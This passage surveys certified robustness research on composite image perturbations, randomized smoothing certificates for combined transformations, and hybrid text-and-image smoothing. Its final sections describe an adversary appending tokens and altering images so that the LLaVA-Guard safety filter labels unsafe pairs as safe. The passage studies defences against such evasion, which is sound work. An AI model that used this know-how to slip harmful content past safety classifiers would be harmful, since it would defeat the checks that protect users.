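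Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, built an attack that searches for a damaging order as well as a damaging size for each change. It combines hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and ℓ∞ noise:

1. Give each change a weight at each position in the sequence.
2. At each position, apply every change separately and blend the resulting images according to the weights.
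3. Raise the weights that increase the classifier's loss, then rescale them with the Sinkhorn algorithm so that every row and column adds up to 1.
4. Turn the weights into a definite order, and use projected gradient descent to adjust the size of each change.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ∞ noise kept 10.8% accuracy when all six changes came in random order and 3.7% when the attacker chose the order. Two perceptually trained networks from Laidlaw and colleagues kept only 2.5% each. Hsiung and colleagues then trained a network on their own composite attacks, which raised accuracy under the attacker's chosen order to 21.8%.

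The next table shows how accuracy on ImageNet falls as the attack adds changes, in percent.

| Training | Unaltered | Hue | + saturation | + rotation | + brightness | + contrast | + ℓ∞ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Composite attacks | 60.0 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 44.5 | 42.2 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

With composite training, the first five changes together cost 21 points, and adding ℓ∞ noise cost another 27. All of these results are empirical.

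Hsiung and colleagues compared rankings of ten leading ℓ∞-robust models. The standard ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.38 with rankings under the composite attack, which they take as a sign that norm-ball tests are incomplete. But the composite-attack rankings under random and chosen perturbation orders had a correlation of only 0.16 with each other, so the models may be too similar to rank reliably.

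### One noise distribution over several parameters

Randomized smoothing can certify a composition by adding noise to all of its parameters at once. If the combined change is additive and the noise on parameters a and b has standard deviations σ_a and σ_b, the answer is safe when

√((a/σ_a)² + (b/σ_b)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Certifying against a brightness change of one standard deviation, or a shift of one standard deviation, requires the winning class to have more than 84.1% of the vote. Certifying against both together requires more than 92.1%.

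Contrast complicates this. Li and colleagues write a combined change of brightness and contrast as eᵏ(x + b). If an adversary applies (k, b) and the classifier then applies its own random (k′, b′), the result is

eᵏ⁺ᵏ′(x + b + e⁻ᵏb′).

The adversary's contrast change rescales the classifier's brightness noise by e⁻ᵏ, so Li and colleagues first bound how far this could lower the winning class's share of the vote. They then apply the condition above with the lower share and the rescaled noise.

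Suppose both kinds of noise have standard deviation 0.4. A brightness change of b = 0.4 alone requires 84.1% of the vote, and multiplying the contrast by 0.6 alone requires 89.9%. If the pair were additive, 94.8% would be enough for both together. The rescaling raises the requirement to 99.7%, which is more than a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies can establish at 99.9% confidence.

Blur and shifts are easier to include, because brightness and contrast treat every pixel alike and give the same result before or after them (apart from clipping). Let D be the combined length of the brightness, contrast and shift changes, each measured in standard deviations of its noise. If the blur noise is exponential with mean m, a blur of squared radius α is safe when

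1 − p < e^(−α/m) · (1 − Φ(D)),

where p is the winning share after the correction for contrast. With D = 1, the other classes may have up to 15.9% of the vote if there is no blur, but only 5.8% if α = m.

For rotation, Li and colleagues keep their grid of rotated images. The classifier adds pixel noise of standard deviation σ and brightness noise of standard deviation σ_b. Let M be the bound on the distance from any rotated image to the nearest one on the grid. A brightness change of up to b and an extra ℓ2 change of up to r are also safe if the certified pixel radius R satisfies

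R > √((M + r)² + (σb/σ_b)²).

The extra ℓ2 change adds directly to M because both are pixel changes and may point in the same direction. The brightness change has its own noise, so it combines with their sum by the Pythagorean theorem.

The table compares certified accuracy for single and combined changes. Where two limits appear, they are for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in that order.

| Changes | Limits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
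|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| Brightness, contrast | ±40% each | 82.4% | 61.4% |
| Blur | radius 4; 6 | 63.6% | 51.6% |
| Shift | 20; 100 pixels | 80.8% | 50.0% |
| Blur, shift, brightness, contrast | radius 1, 5 pixels, ±10%; radius 3.2, 10 pixels, ±20% | 58.2% | 32.8% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Rotation, brightness | ±30°, ±20% | 61.4% | 26.8% |
| Rotation, brightness, ℓ2 change | ±30°, ±20%, 0.05 | 55.2% | 26.6% |

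Adding brightness changes to rotation lowers certified accuracy only slightly. Combining four changes lowers it much more, to below the level for any of them alone, even though the limits on each change are much smaller. The ImageNet certificate for all four is still meaningful, because the strongest attack tested left an ordinary network with 4.0% accuracy, while the smoothed classifier kept 47.4%.

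Li and colleagues doubt that much longer combinations are worth certifying. The images become hard for people to recognize, and every change that needs a grid multiplies the number of images needed. If rotation and scaling each needed 556 steps, their combination would need 309,136 images.

### Following a path through the parameters

Li and colleagues' method needs a new derivation for each combination of perturbations. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces the derivation with a numerical procedure for any resolvable combination, meaning that applying the combination twice is equivalent to applying it once with different parameters.

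Let h be the smoothed probability of the correct class for the original image. The procedure follows a path in parameter space from no change to the change in question. At each point it bounds how fast the probability can change by a product p(u) · g(β), where u is the current probability of a wrong answer and β the current parameters. The answer is safe along the whole path if

∫ g(β) along the path < ∫ du/p(u) from 1 − h to ½.

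The left side is the most damage the change can do, and the right side is the damage needed for the predicted class to lose its majority. For a single additive parameter with Gaussian noise, the condition reduces to the usual |β| < σΦ⁻¹(h).

When p and g have no formula, the program estimates them by sampling noisy images and working out which base classifier would make the probability change fastest. It does this once for each transformation and reuses the result for every image. Korzh and colleagues found that using more samples barely changed the estimates, but an estimate that is too low could still produce a false certificate. Their stated confidence of 99.9% covers only the estimate of h.

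The table gives their certified accuracy on ImageNet and the figures they report for the method of Li and colleagues.

| Changes | Limits | Korzh and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 69% | 68% |
| Shift | ±56 pixels | 49% | 28% |
| Brightness, contrast | ±0.4, factor 0.6–1.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Brightness, shift | ±0.2, ±56 pixels | 46% | 2% |
| Contrast, shift | factor 0.8–1.2, ±25 pixels | 9% | – |
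| Contrast, brightness, shift | factor 0.8–1.2, ±0.2, ±15 pixels | 6% | – |
| Shift, blur, brightness, contrast | ±3 pixels, blur 1–3, ±0.1, factor 0.95–1.05 | 20% | – |

A better bound is unlikely to explain the gap between 46% and 2%. Brightness and shifts are additive, and for additive Gaussian noise the standard formula already gives the best bound possible from the vote shares alone. Differences in the networks or settings, or numerical error, are more likely explanations. Li and colleagues themselves reported 32.8% for all four changes with larger limits, though they used 100,000 samples per image instead of 1,000.

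Korzh and colleagues attribute the low figures for contrast changes combined with shifts to too much noise, which often leaves the correct class with less than half the vote.

### Text and images together

Some classifiers read text and an image together. A safety filter, for example, may have to flag a photograph and caption that are insulting only in combination. An adversary can both add words, which are discrete, and change pixel values, which are continuous. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies both changes at once. Its smoothed classifier replaces random tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds Gaussian noise to the image.

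The proof is based on the base classifier that an attack would hurt most. For each noisy copy, the likelihood ratio γ is the copy's likelihood under the attacked input divided by its likelihood under the original. The worst classifier gives the original label to the copies with the lowest ratios, which become rarer after the attack. Because the text noise and image noise are independent, γ is the product of a text ratio γ₁ and an image ratio γ₂, and the worst classifier gives the original label to every copy with γ₁ · γ₂ ≤ t, where t is a threshold. The cutoff for γ₂ therefore depends on the text, so a pair of separate cutoffs cannot reproduce this classifier.

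Delattre and colleagues illustrate this with a token that has two noisy versions, one with a ratio of 1 and the other with a very large ratio. The ratios must average 1 under the original noise, so these cannot be the only two versions, but the argument works if one ratio is below 1 and the other is above 1.

For example, let the text be a single token, a, which the noise turns into b 25% of the time. The adversary replaces a with b, so the noisy token is b 75% of the time. The ratios are 1/3 for a and 3 for b. The adversary also moves the image by a distance of 1, and the image noise has σ = 1. Only u, the image noise along the direction of that move, matters. Suppose the base classifier answers "unsafe" if the token is a and u is below 2.50, or if the token is b and u is below 0.30.

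| Attack | "Unsafe" with token a | "Unsafe" with token b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% × 99.4% | 25% × 61.8% | 90.0% |
| Text | 25% × 99.4% | 75% × 61.8% | 71.2% |
| Image | 75% × 93.3% | 25% × 24.2% | 76.0% |
| Both | 25% × 93.3% | 75% × 24.2% | 41.5% |

Separate certificates, computed only from the 90% vote, guarantee the majority class at least 70% of the vote under the text attack and at least 61% under the image attack. Both certificates are correct, but the two attacks together overturn the majority.

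The hybrid certificate finds this worst case by solving for one number, t. For an image change of length r, let

c(z₁) = r/(2σ) + (σ/r) · (ln t − ln γ₁(z₁))

be the cutoff on the image noise when the noisy text is z₁. The program chooses t so that the average of Φ(c(z₁)) over the original text noise equals p_A. The worst-case vote is then the average of Φ(c(z₁) − r/σ) over the attacked text noise. In the example, t = 2.46 gives the cutoffs 2.50 and 0.30 and a worst case of 41.5%.

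The first average always rises with t, so the program can find t by bisection. For the text noise used here, the result depends only on how many tokens the adversary changes, so the program doesn't have to try every possible wording.

### Tests on census data and a safety filter

On a dataset of census records, Delattre and colleagues smoothed a linear classifier that predicts income. When the adversary could not change categorical fields such as occupation, more than 30% of records were certifiable at an ℓ2 radius of 1.9 in the standardized numerical fields. When the adversary could change two categorical fields, no record was certifiable beyond a radius of 0.75.

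Their main test used LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels pairs of text and image as safe or unsafe. The adversary appends tokens to the text and changes the image to make an unsafe pair look safe. Among pairs that at least one method could certify, the hybrid method's average image radius was 3.76 with one appended token, compared with 3.99 for smoothing the image alone. Its average text budget was 3.07 tokens, compared with 3.26 for smoothing the text alone. The two hybrid averages do not hold at the same time. With three appended tokens and an image radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 36% to 38%, and with five tokens it was close to zero.

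If the adversary could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average budget fell to 0.33 tokens. The noise must then cover the whole prompt, which often destroys its meaning. With σ = 1, this noise lowered the filter's accuracy to 32.9%, compared with 91.0% when the noise affected only appended tokens.

These budgets depend on an unusual voting rule, under which the smoothed filter flags a pair if the probability of "unsafe" exceeds 0.0046% instead of 50%. With σ = 1 and noise on the image alone, a pair that the base model flags in half of the noisy copies gets a radius of 3.91, whereas a majority vote would give it a radius of zero. The low threshold makes false alarms on harmless pairs more likely. It is also hard to apply in practice, because if an attack pushed the probability down to the threshold, a sample of 10,000 noisy copies would contain no "unsafe" vote 63% of the time.

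The evaluation set is small and selective. Delattre and colleagues built 400 pairs from a collection of hateful memes, keeping only those where the model rated the text and image safe separately but unsafe together. The averages above come from a subset of 100. In another test, raising the share of randomly replaced tokens from 10% to 50% increased the average text budget from 2.29 to 4.00 tokens but reduced the share of certified pairs from 82.35% to 58.82%. Both percentages are multiples of 1/17, so that test may have used as few as 17 pairs. On a broader safety benchmark, only 7.5% of 1,680 samples met the selection rule. Their average budgets were similar, at 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37.

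Delattre and colleagues also compared their method with MMCert, an earlier certificate that classifies random subsets of the words and image patches. They report that MMCert certified none of 100 pairs when it kept half of each input. But the average probability of "unsafe" in that test was 12%, about 2,600 times the threshold for the hybrid filter, so MMCert apparently had to meet a much stricter standard.

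Hybrid certification took about 500 seconds per pair on one H100 GPU, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. Running LLaVA-Guard on noisy copies took nearly all of that time, while solving for t and the related calculations took less than a second.
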